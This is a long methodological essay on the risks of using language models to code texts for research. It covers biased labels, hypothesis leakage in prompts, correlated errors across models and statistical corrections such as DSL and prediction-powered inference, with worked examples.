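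Other features of the study raise the risk it reports. About half of its hypotheses came from splitting the texts automatically, for example by a common word, by length or at random, and few researchers would test those. In about 34% to 42% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, the differences estimated from the model's labels and from the human labels were not statistically distinguishable. In some of these cases, the two estimates were similar but their p-values fell on opposite sides of 0.05.

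The newest models in the study date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 very likely make fewer errors. Their errors still differ from model to model. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports widespread disagreement even among frontier models and argues that choosing a model implicitly means choosing its pattern of errors.

### Models that lean in opposite directions

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) used tweets to test three open 7-billion-parameter models for social-desirability bias, a preference for answers that sound acceptable over answers that fit the text. The table compares the human labels with the models' estimates from a prompt that contained only the task.

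| Labels from | Tweets labelled as hate speech | Tweets labelled as against abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 43.0% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr | 43.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 75.2% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.6% | 43.9% |

Mistral labelled 60% of the harmless tweets as hate speech. Zephyr mostly erred the other way, missing 73% of the tweets the human coders marked as offensive. A sensitive subject can lead one model to underuse a harsh label and another to overuse it. The models differ in several ways, so the test can't establish whether their training to be polite and safe caused these tendencies.

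Zephyr matched the share of hateful tweets exactly, but only by accident. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets, which make up 43% of the total, and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the rest. Each error comes to 13.6% of all tweets, so they cancel out. A researcher who checked only the overall share would see no error.

Kotte warns that switching models in the middle of a project can reverse a conclusion. A model's bias alone doesn't do this if the same model codes everything and makes errors at the same rates in every group. Suppose two forums have true hate-speech rates of 50% and 40%. Mistral would report about 78% and 74%, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. But if the researcher codes the first forum with Zephyr, and its company then withdraws it, so that Mistral has to code the second, the reported rates become 46% and 74%, which wrongly makes the second forum look far worse.

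When the models' error rates also differ between the groups, the researcher can get a different answer from each model and choose the answer she prefers.

### Telling the model the hypothesis

A prompt can also reveal the researchers' hypothesis. "We are studying how unrest brought down old regimes. Rate the instability in this dispatch" gives the model both the theory and the outcome. A loaded category name, or worked examples that all support the theory, can reveal the hypothesis less openly. Many projects don't tell human coders the hypothesis, so that it won't bias their coding.

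No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect by giving a model the same texts and codebook with and without the hypothesis. Part of the study by Thomas and colleagues comes closest. It used two tasks in which the effect a researcher might hope for was absent. One used the set of peer reviews. In the other, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories, as if testing a diet that had begun between them. There was no diet, and the second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs.

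Two of the prompts hinted at the hoped-for answer. The "directional" prompt presented polished wording as a possible sign of AI, and the second day as a follow-up in which people might have switched to healthier food. The "framed" prompt described the detection method or the diet as promising and added rules for unclear cases. The table gives averages across the 17 to 19 models with usable answers.

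| Prompt | Reviews labelled as AI (truth: 0%) | Second day labelled as lower (truth: about 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.4% | 50.6% |
| Directional | 1.0% | 50.7% |
| Framed | 1.5% | 49.4% |

The hints had no visible effect on the diaries and a small one on the reviews. GPT-5.1 Chat shifted the most, labelling 2 reviews as AI with the plain prompt and 8 with each of the other two. This is mildly reassuring, but the prompts differed in more than the hint, and calorie counts leave less room for interpretation than political instability does.

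Models are much more compliant when a user openly asks for a slanted account. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote about 500 contested events in formats such as museum labels and news articles. With neutral prompts, 11% to 32% of the texts failed to match the factual account, compared with 81% to 97% when the prompt requested the revisionist version. Writing a text on request differs from choosing a category, so these figures probably far exceed any effect on coding. Songhori's scoring prompt, which named *The Narrow Corridor*, lies somewhere between a neutral prompt and an open request for a slanted account.

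The simplest precaution is to leave the hypothesis out of the prompt. If the category definitions make the hypothesis obvious, researchers could code a few hundred texts twice, once with the hypothesis in the prompt and once with its opposite. Any systematic difference between the two sets of labels would come from the prompt.

### Committing in advance

Preregistration works in an ordinary experiment because the researcher publishes her plan before the data exist, so she can't adjust it to fit them. When she uses a language model to code a text archive, both are available from the start, so she could try 50 configurations in private and then register the one that worked.

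Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the study for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops the prompt on current models, then registers:

- the exact prompts, settings and statistical tests
- the rules for reading replies and handling invalid ones
- which future models qualify, in terms precise enough for an outsider to apply

She then runs the study on the first qualifying model to come out. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait would have been about ten days.

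To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues checked 20 models, each with 11 configurations, for false effects. They counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. An effect disappeared with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). They also preregistered a run, in which 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

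Chance explains much of the diary result. Random guessing would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. The models did so in 44 of the 173 combinations that had a later model for comparison, or 25%, and the next model repeated the effect in 27% of those 44 cases. A false effect with one model therefore barely helped to predict one with the next. Only two combinations reached 59%, the threshold for significance in a one-sided test on 100 pairs. The peer reviews are better evidence of a real slant, because a false effect with one model recurred with the next in 26% of cases, against an overall rate of 12%.

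Preregistering before the model is released should still work well against selection, since nobody can tune a prompt on an unreleased model. It does nothing about errors that models share, such as giving the textbook answer when evidence is missing. A result that depends on such errors will survive preregistration and look stronger because of it.

### Repeated runs and full reporting

Camuffo and colleagues recommend repeating the coding with several runs of one configuration, with several prompts and with several models. Repeated runs reveal only the randomness in a model's replies, and there is little of it at a temperature of zero. Varying the wording shows whether a result depends on one phrase, as reversing the codebook entries did for event coding, but only changing the model can reveal a model's own slant.

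Averaging over models worked well on the V-Dem questions but helps less in Kotte's test. The three models' average for hate speech is 62.9%, and the human figure is 43%. The average is closer to the human figure than Mistral's or Qwen2.5's result, but further from it than Zephyr's.

Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to register their configurations in advance and report the results of all of them. A reader can then see whether a finding appears in 80 of 90 configurations or in 4. This prevents researchers from picking a favorite afterward, but only if the list is complete. Thomas and colleagues object that the researcher still decides which checks to run, and that checklists depend on her honesty. A public registration makes omissions easier to spot. Tuning a prompt to agree better with a hand-coded sample, as Fang and colleagues did for the study goals, differs from choosing a configuration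 by its results, because the researcher can do it without looking at the result she hopes for. Xu and colleagues add that pushing agreement beyond what an ambiguous task allows may only teach the model the coders' quirks.

Full reporting can also make a wrong result look robust. Kotte ran the abortion task with four prompts on each of the three models. The human coders had marked 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion, but the share was below half in 11 of the 12 combinations and 53.9% in the other. A researcher who registered all 12, ran them once and reported every one would still have concluded that opponents were a minority.

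## Checking the coding: what each test can detect

Reporting every configuration shows whether a result depends on the setup, but the codes can still be wrong in all of them. To check for such errors, researchers compare the codes with, for example, hand-coded cases, a second model's answers, the source text or an established theory. Each comparison detects some of the ways a model's expectations get into the data and misses others.

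### Agreement with a hand-coded sample

The usual check is to hand-code a sample and measure how often the model's codes match the hand-assigned ones. Fang and colleagues divide the hand-coded cases into three parts. Researchers write and revise prompts on 10–20% of them, choose among the finished prompts on another 40–60%, and measure agreement on the remaining 20–30%. If they skip the last step, the reported score will probably be too high, as it was for the German patent pages.

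Even an unbiased final score is an average, so it can hide differential error. In the hypothetical table of 200 polities, where the model fills gaps in the sources from a textbook theory, its accuracy is 80% for both large and small polities. A researcher who compares accuracy between the groups will find nothing wrong. But the errors differ in direction, so she has to compare the average error (the model's code minus the true one) between the groups. She should also check whether the average error varies with each of the other variables in the analysis.

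Here, a random sample of 20 polities from each group would usually be enough. It would contain about four errors per group, and if their direction had nothing to do with size, four false "present" and four false "absent" codes would fall in the pattern the theory predicts only once in 70 times. Smaller biases are much harder to find. For example, a model might wrongly record an attack on civilians in 10% of 5,000 news reports about soldiers and 2% of 5,000 about rebels. This false gap of 8 percentage points is far larger than chance would produce in so many reports. But a hand-coded sample of 50 reports from each group would contain about five such errors for soldiers and one for rebels, and that difference is not statistically significant.

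The choice of cases to hand-code matters more than their number. People prefer well-documented cases because they are easier to code. In the 200-polity table, these are the 120 cases that the sources settle, and the model codes all of them correctly. A researcher who checked only these would report 100% agreement and a kappa of 1, but the table would still contain its false 40-point gap. A random sample of 50 polities would include about 20 of the silent cases. If the coders left those open, the comparison would show that the model had coded cases the sources don't settle.

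Researchers often report only a single agreement score even when the direction of error matters. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) uses a model to sort software-engineering papers by the problem they address. Its labels had a kappa of 0.72 against hand coding on 350 randomly chosen cases, and the study cites this to support its description of how research is distributed across the whole field. But that distribution is accurate only if the errors roughly cancel out, and a model can reach a kappa of 0.72 while consistently assigning papers on one topic to another.

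### Blind double coding

In blind double coding, two people code the same cases without seeing each other's codes or the model's. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* includes such a test on 88 papers. Choosing among 22 research problems, the two people agreed on 66% of the papers. The model agreed with one of them on 67% and with the other on 82%. The 67% is about the same as the agreement between the two people, though it would look poor without that comparison.

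For ratings on an ordered scale, Xu and colleagues use their extra pair of coders to compare how often the people and the model miss the agreed rating by one step. If the model misses in 20% of cases and the people in 10%, the method attributes 10 / (10 + 20), or a third, of the model's misses to ambiguity in the task and the rest to the model. The calculation uses only these two rates, so the result would be the same if the people's misses were scattered and the model's all fell among small polities.

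Blind coding also can't remove the influence of a textbook theory that both coders have learned. Hiding the variable that the analysis will test helps more. A coder who doesn't know how large a polity was can't use a theory about size to guess whether it had a standing army. For the same reason, it mattered that the people who checked Claude's coding of writing systems did not know the scripts' dates. Hiding a polity's size is fairly easy for an obscure kingdom but nearly impossible for one as well known as Rome.

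### When people see the model's answer first

Many projects have people review the model's codes instead of coding from scratch, partly to save time. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling ambiguous videos averaged 146 seconds with AI suggestions and 190 seconds without.

However, labels that people produce by reviewing a model's output are not an independent reference for checking that model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community health, and a label counted if at least three of the five chose it. People who worked alone chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When people saw GPT-4's labels first, they chose 81% to 87% of them, depending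 on how the suggestions were displayed. They did not work faster, but they felt more confident.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels people produced alone and 0.79 against the labels they produced after seeing its suggestions. The findings about the conversations also changed, with "Basing decisions on data" appearing as a motive in 4 excerpts when people worked alone and in 19 when they saw the suggestions.

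The labels in this experiment were matters of interpretation, and the workers had no special knowledge of the subject. Specialists might be less swayed by the suggestions, and some of the suggestions may have been better than the unaided labels. But a researcher can't establish that they were better by asking people who have already seen them.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment using a task with definite answers. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They labelled each figure as coming from an AI, but had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. Reviewers caught 82% of errors in the figure itself, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions.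 People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no difference.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so the 31% may partly reflect how hard the definitions were. Either way, reviewers are good at finding obvious errors and poor at finding codes that look plausible but break a rule, as codes that a model takes from a theory usually do.

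Suppose a reviewer checks all 200 polities, corrects 31% of the model's 40 wrong codes, and changes no other codes. About 28 wrong codes remain, and the false gap shrinks only from 40 points to 28. If the researcher then scores the model against the reviewed table, the two differ in about 12 cases, so the model's accuracy appears to be 94% when it is actually 80%.

One of the ways Fang and colleagues list to obtain reference labels is to have a strong model, ideally not the one under test, draft them for people to verify. This saves work, but these experiments suggest that the reference labels would keep many of the drafting model's errors. It is safer for people to code first, save their codes, and only then look at the model's answers to find what they missed.

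### Agreement between models

Checking the coding with a second model costs little and often exposes random mistakes. On the unreadable patches of Uruguayan microfilm, different models invented different words, so comparing two transcripts would have revealed the invention. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right, because models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also cluster on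 them. But a textbook theory supplies the same kind of tempting wrong answer for a case with poor sources.

A majority vote among models doesn't correct errors that most of them share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

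*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the earlier formula for averaging coders, r + (1 − r)/k, averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 leaves 85% of a single model's error variance, while averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 leaves 47% of a single person's. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, and the figure for people comes from other research. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not lower the correlation, so leaked answers don't explain it.

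Pairing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10% and the errors are independent, the models share an error on 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family, they share an error on 4.2%. With the 0.26 measured across families, the figure is 3.3%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the 4.2% to 2.0%, so improving accuracy helps more than choosing models from different families. In the same study's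 tests of 15 open models, choosing from different families slightly reduced shared errors under one method of reading the models' verdicts and slightly increased them under another.

They also propose a check that needs no hand-coded labels. The researcher gives each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that a polity had writing and that it had none. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The check detects confusion and a tendency to accept any claim. A model whose answers follow a theory will consistently accept one claim and reject the other, so it passes.

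### Are models and people equivalent coders?

When human coders disagree with each other, a mismatch between a model and one of them may not be the model's mistake. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, and that models tend to disagree with people on the texts where people also disagree. They set aside one of their three human coders at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. On the seven more reliable tasks, models matched the coder who was set aside on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of those where they split.

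Five political scientists with expertise in two of the topics agreed with each other on 93% of the texts that the models coded alike, but on only 60% of those the models coded differently.

Nakamura and colleagues therefore call people and models observationally equivalent, because when both use the same codebook, the pattern of agreement gives no reason to treat the model's label as the mistaken one. They conclude that researchers should not automatically prefer the human label. Researchers should work on writing clearer codebooks, and they can use disagreement among models to find the texts that people need to review.

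This is a good argument against treating hand codes as the truth, but equal agreement does not make the codes equally safe to analyse. Among the 200 polities, random errors lowered kappa as much as theory-driven errors did, although only the theory-driven errors created a false gap. Nakamura and colleagues compared how often coders disagree and on which texts, but that comparison does not show whether the errors vary with another variable.

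Reviewing only the texts on which models disagree would also miss the most worrying cases. If a source is silent and all 13 models fill in the same textbook code, the text won't be flagged for review. Nakamura and colleagues partly guard against this by also having people assess a random subset.

Models and human coders can also be equivalent because both are unreliable. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical habits in language-processing papers, had four people mark which of 151 items were straw men. One marked 7 and another 42. GPT-6 models given only the definition had a kappa of 0.14 to 0.17 with one of the coders, about as low as the coders' kappas with each other. By this measure the models did as well as people, but neither set of labels would be much use in a regression.

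### Requiring a passage for every code

A researcher can check a code against its source by having the model return an exact quotation and page number with each answer. A program searches the document for the quotation, and a person reads the passage and decides whether it supports the code. In recall-based coding there is no document to search, so the researcher must first find the work that the model names.

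*The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) describes what can go wrong when a historian of Nazi Germany checks references in this way. ChatGPT pointed her to a real entry in Joseph Goebbels's diary that mentioned an antisemitic children's book. In a later session, ChatGPT's answer was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to a work by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart and added a date and a plausible context. A link that ChatGPT described as scholarly led to a neo-Nazi edition of the children's book.

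The quoted words must be in the named document, and the document must match the model's description of it. Waddington noticed the errors because she already knew the material. Someone who doesn't can use a program to search for the quotation, but judging whether a passage supports a code still takes a reader who understands the codebook and the period.

If a model transcribed a scanned page and invented a phrase, a search of its transcript will find the phrase. To catch the error, the program has to search a separate transcription, or the reader has to look at the image.

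Requiring a supporting passage for each code is the best test for a theory that fills gaps in the sources, provided the rule also applies to codes of "absent". In the 200-polity table, the rule removes the 40 large polities that the model coded as "present" because of the theory, and 30 of the remaining 60 (50%) have the trait. But projects often require evidence only for "present" codes. The 40 small polities that the model coded as "absent" because of the theory would then stay in the table, where 30 of 100 small polities have the trait, and the false gap would still be 20 points. To support an "absent" code, the model should cite a source that would have mentioned the trait if it had existed, such as a complete list of a king's officials.

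Quotations are much less useful for detecting hindsight bias, because a model can overrate the instability of a regime that later fell and still accurately quote the dispatch about unpaid troops.

Quotations don't reveal omissions either. In June 2025, Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management practices. All four gave detailed answers but left out Indigenous practices, which environmental scholars have documented extensively. Every sentence in those answers could have had a sound reference. Someone has to start from the sources and look for what the table lacks, as with the missing deaths in the Havana prison registers.

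### An "unknown" category

Adding an "unknown" category to the codebook is easy, but models differ in how readily they use it. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) estimated the positions of European parties from 235 election manifestos. A model summarised what each manifesto said about one of six issues, such as immigration or taxes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then each scored the summary from 1 to 7, or marked it as not applicable if it contained no clear position.

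The share of missing scores depended mostly on which model had written the summary. It was 9% for summaries by GPT-4o, 16% for Gemini's and 21% for Claude's. Benoit and colleagues read the summaries and found that when a manifesto did not mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to note this and then infer a position from the manifesto's general ideology. Claude and Gemini were more likely to note only that the issue was not mentioned. Benoit and colleagues leave it to the researcher to decide which is better. But in a study of whether parties' positions on different issues go together, using GPT-4o's inferences would be circular, because they assume that a party's position on one issue matches its positions on the others.

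A missing score can also mean that the model failed to find the answer. When Benoit and colleagues had the models score entire manifestos instead of summaries, many more scores were missing.

Researchers can test how a model uses the "unknown" category by deleting the relevant passage from some documents and checking whether its answer changes to "unknown". The models that coded terrorist attacks from summaries would probably have done badly on this test.

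Unknown codes are useful only if the analysis keeps them visible. For cases that the codebook can't settle, Nakamura and colleagues suggest computing each average twice, first with all of them coded 0 and then with all coded 1. For the 200 polities, this gives a range of 30% to 70% for both groups. The true gap could then be anywhere from 40 points in favour of the theory to 40 points against it, which accurately reflects the sources.

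### Cases the model can't have seen

To find out whether a model is repeating an existing dataset, researchers compare its accuracy on older, published cases with its accuracy on cases from after its training cutoff or from unpublished archives. Much lower accuracy on the second group suggests memorization, although those cases may also be harder. For variables that change slowly, such as V-Dem's ratings, high accuracy on cases from after the cutoff is only weak evidence against memorization, because the model can score well by repeating earlier ratings.

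Scoring a model on unseen documents can reveal that it relies on a learned theory only if the sample includes cases that contradict the theory. Suppose archaeologists dig up a large, previously unknown city, and a model codes their unpublished field notes. If the notes don't mention an army, the model may still record one because large polities usually have them. Later finds might show that this code is wrong.

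### Agreement with an established theory

When no reference data exist, researchers sometimes check whether the codes behave as an accepted theory predicts. Benoit and colleagues did this with coalition governments. They had already shown that their estimates of party positions correlated at around 0.9 with expert surveys on most issues, though much less on decentralisation. They then used the same method on 23 coalition agreements, which set out the partners' joint policy and had no expert ratings.

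Most formal models of how parties form governments predict that a coalition's policy on an issue will lie somewhere between the positions of its members. If it lay outside that range, all the members would prefer to move it back inside. The table shows how often the estimates met this prediction. The hand-coded estimates come from projects in which people sorted each sentence into a policy category, and the position depends on the balance between sentences on each side of the issue.

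| Issue | Language models | Hand-coded sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 76% | 36% |
| Social issues | 75% | 45% |
| Immigration | 53% | 14% |
| European Union | 57% | 45% |
| Environment | 78% | 18% |
| Decentralisation | 43% | 61% |
| Overall | 64% | 38% |

The models' estimates match the theory much better, and Benoit and colleagues count this as evidence that the estimates are valid. They add that a position outside the range isn't necessarily wrong, because all the partners may have promised something they could not deliver.

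The models' knowledge of parties could explain part of the fit. Coalition agreements usually name the partners, and a model trained on decades of European political news associates each party with a set of views. When an agreement is vague, the model may place it between the partners' positions, where a government of those parties would normally stand.

Benoit and colleagues checked for this by removing party names from the summaries and scoring them again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. But names appeared in only 1,412 of the 2,892 summaries, and the comparison covers 2,298 pairs of scores, so in at least 886 pairs the model scored the same text twice. More importantly, the model that wrote the summaries had read the original documents with the names in them. The test also used GPT-4o's summaries, which were the most likely to contain an inferred position that the document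 did not state.

They have better evidence that the models did not simply repeat the expert surveys. The models' scores for decentralisation matched the experts' poorly, whereas a model that had memorised the surveys would have matched them on every issue. They also argue that no published estimates of these coalition positions existed for a model to learn. Both points concern memorised scores, but a model needs only a general idea of where the parties stand to place a coalition between them.

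Still, 36% of the models' estimates fell outside the range, so the models were not strictly following the theory. Hand coding probably scored low for a simpler reason, which is that its scale is noisy. The scale is the logarithm of one percentage of the text minus the logarithm of another, with 0.5 first added to each percentage, and it jumps when the percentages are small. If an agreement devotes 4% of its sentences to environmental protection and 1% to economic growth, its score is −1.1. Without that 1%, the score is −2.2. A noisy measure will often put a coalition outside its members' range, while averaging up to 18 model scores removes much of the noise from the models' estimates.

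The models' estimates may well be the better ones, but the fit can't establish that. A coder who gave every coalition the average of its members' positions would always meet the prediction without reading a single agreement. A stronger test would remove the names before the summary stage and check how often each estimate falls within the range of some other coalition's members. If that happened nearly as often as estimates fell within the range of their own coalition's members, the fit would be weak evidence that the models had measured these particular agreements.

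If researchers accept a dataset because it fits the theory that coalition policy lies between the partners' positions, nobody should later use its estimates to test that theory. The researchers would have rejected the dataset, or kept revising the prompts, if it had not fit.

### Which test finds which leak

The hand-coded sample in the table is random. People coded it without seeing the model's answers, and the researcher compared the errors across the variables in the analysis. Two other tests cover some of the gaps. Altering the codebook or swapping actors' names shows whether a model applies the definitions, and masking or using date-limited models can reduce hindsight.

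| Leak | Hand-coded sample | Second model | Quoted passages | "Unknown" category | New cases | Fit to theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | Yes | Often | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Omitted detail | If coders read the whole source | Sometimes | No | No | No | No |
| Theory fills gaps in the sources | If coders leave the gaps open | Rarely | Yes, if "absent" codes need one too | If the model uses it | Rarely | No, the fit improves |
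| Everyday meaning replaces the codebook's | Yes | Rarely | If the reader applies the codebook | No | No | No |
| Hindsight | If coders don't know the outcome | Rarely | Rarely | No | For recent events only | No, the fit may improve |
| Memorised dataset | Not if that dataset is the reference | Rarely | Often | No | Yes, unless values rarely change | No |
| Setup chosen for its results | If the sample is large | Often | Rarely | No | If the setup stays fixed | No |

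## Correcting estimates with a hand-coded sample

A researcher can use a random hand-coded sample to correct her estimates as well as to find a model's errors. She has the model code every case and people code a random sample, then uses the differences between the two sets of codes to measure the average size and direction of the errors and subtract them from her result. She still doesn't know which of the unchecked codes are wrong, but the averages and regression coefficients she calculates are right apart from sampling error.

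### The corrected value

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version of this method design-based supervised learning (DSL). In its simplest form, it replaces each code with

corrected value = model code + (R / π) × (hand code − model code).

R is 1 if the case is in the hand-coded sample and 0 if it isn't, and π is the case's probability of being sampled. For cases outside the sample, the second term is zero, so the model's code is used unchanged. For cases in the sample, the second term is the correction for the model's error, multiplied by 1/π to account for similar errors in cases nobody checked.

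Suppose a polity's probability π of entering the hand-coded sample is 0.25, and the model codes it as having a standing army (1) when it had none (0). If the polity enters the sample, its corrected value is 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3. Otherwise it is 1. The average over all the samples the researcher might have drawn is 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0, which is the hand code. A value of −3 makes no sense for a single polity, but the researcher only uses the values in sums and averages.

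The same holds for any code. R is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, so R/π averages 1, and the average corrected value is model code + (hand code − model code) = hand code. The model's code cancels out, so the result holds even if the model's errors vary with a polity's size or date, or all favour the theory. The proof requires only that the researcher knows π for each case and that π is never zero. Drawing the sample at random by computer from a complete list meets both conditions.

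Egami and colleagues' full version also trains a small statistical model on the hand-coded cases to predict the hand code from the language model's code and other known variables. This prediction replaces the language model's code in the formula. A poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. They train this small model on one part of the sample and correct the estimate with another, so that no case is used to predict its own hand code.

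In one test, a model labelled 500 texts as misinformation or not with 78% accuracy, and its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. Correcting the estimates with 100 hand-coded texts left no measurable bias, and 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the right value. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the 100 hand-coded texts alone.

### The correction applied to 200 polities

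In the hypothetical table of 200 polities, the model codes a trait as present in 70% of large polities and 30% of small ones, although the true figure is 50% for both. Suppose specialists have better sources than the model did and can determine whether any given polity had the trait. They code 25 polities from each group, so π is 0.25.

| | Large polities | Small polities |
|---|---|---|
| Model's share coded present | 0.70 | 0.30 |
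| Average error in the sample (model − hand) | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Corrected share | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On average, five of the 25 large polities in the sample have a false "present" code, a share of 0.20. The correction gives 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 for large polities and 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 for small ones, so the false gap of 40 points disappears.

An actual sample may contain three such errors or seven. Each sampled large polity has an error of 1 with probability 0.2 and of 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The standard error for one group is √(0.16 / 25) = 0.08, and for the gap between the groups it is 0.08 × √2, or about 0.11. With the hand codes alone, the variance would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the standard error of the gap about 0.14. (These figures ignore the fact that the sample covers a quarter of each group, which would lower both by about 13%.)

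Although the model's codes were biased, combining them with the specialists' 25 hand codes per group made the corrected estimate as precise as one from 39 hand codes per group. But its 95% interval runs about 22 points in either direction, so there could still be a modest real gap.

A worse model can make the estimate less precise than an estimate from the hand codes alone. If the model miscoded 30% of polities at random, equally often in each direction, the variance of its errors would be 0.30, which is more than the 0.25 variance of the hand codes themselves.

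### Other ways to combine the codes

The subtraction above is also the basic formula of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for fields such as astronomy and genomics. For a share, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula as the model's share over all cases minus the model's average error in the hand-coded sample. PPI uses the model's predictions unchanged, while DSL learns from the hand codes how to improve them and is designed for samples in which some cases are more likely to be selected than others. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues compared the two at the sample sizes researchers use in practice and found a trade-off between bias and precision.

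*PPI++* (2023) handles a poor model by adding a weight, λ, estimated from the data. The estimate uses the model's codes fully when λ is 1 and ignores them when λ is 0. For the model that miscodes 30% of polities at random, the best λ is 0.4, which lowers the variance from 0.30 at λ = 1 to 0.21. With this weight, the model's codes slightly improve the estimate instead of making it worse.

All of these methods fail if the hand codes used for the correction also shaped the model's codes. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing the same data makes the errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. Suppose a researcher revises her prompt until the model matches 50 hand-coded polities, then uses those 50 for the correction. The measured error will be close to zero, so the correction will leave most of the false gap in place. She needs a separate random sample,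 or a procedure that keeps the two uses apart. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) provides such a procedure for models trained on the hand-coded sample.

Confidence-driven inference has people code more of the cases the language model is likely to get wrong. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) ask the model how likely each of its answers is to be correct. A small program learns from the first hand codes how this confidence relates to error, and gives cases with a larger expected error a higher probability π of being hand-coded. Dividing each hand-coded case's correction by π keeps the estimate unbiased, and a weight like the one in PPI++ limits the harm from a bad model.

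They tested the method on five estimates with GPT-4o's labels and 500 hand codes. The table shows how many extra hand codes the model's labels were worth. The last column gives the share of 90% intervals that contained the right value when the researcher treated the model's labels as correct.

| Estimate | Gain, confidence-driven sample | Gain, uniform sample without λ | Coverage, model's labels only |
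|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words and politeness | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| "We" and politeness | +319% | −8% | 69% |
| Words like "proven" and stance on global warming | +103% | +14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news | +30% | +21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news | +64% | +61% | 90% |

On the global warming task, the intervals computed from the model's labels never contained the right value, and the estimated relationship had the wrong sign. Yet GPT-4o agreed with the human coders more closely on this task than on the others (a kappa of 0.57).

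Sampling by confidence is risky for historians, because a model that follows a textbook theory may be confident where it is wrong. If such a case has a 0.02 probability of being sampled (π), it will rarely enter the sample, but when it does, its error is multiplied by 50. The estimate remains right on average but varies widely from sample to sample. In their tests of the method, Baumann and colleagues had the program choose some cases uniformly at random, which limits this variation.

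### What correction costs

Baumann and colleagues found that using models to label texts can lead to wrong conclusions, and they compared 21 ways of using hand codes to prevent this. They tried three ways of choosing which texts to hand-code, three ways of using the hand codes (alone, mixed with the model's labels, or mixed and corrected) and three ways of choosing the model. The choice of model doesn't matter when the hand codes are used alone, so there are 21 combinations rather than 27.

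Tests that used only 100 hand codes found a difference for about 10% of the hypotheses where there was none. Mixing the hand codes with the model's labels, without a correction, raised this rate to between 30% and 40%. Confidence-driven inference brought it down to the intended 5%, and DSL also reduced it a great deal. But the share of real differences missed was up to 60 percentage points higher with the corrected estimates than with the uncorrected mixtures.

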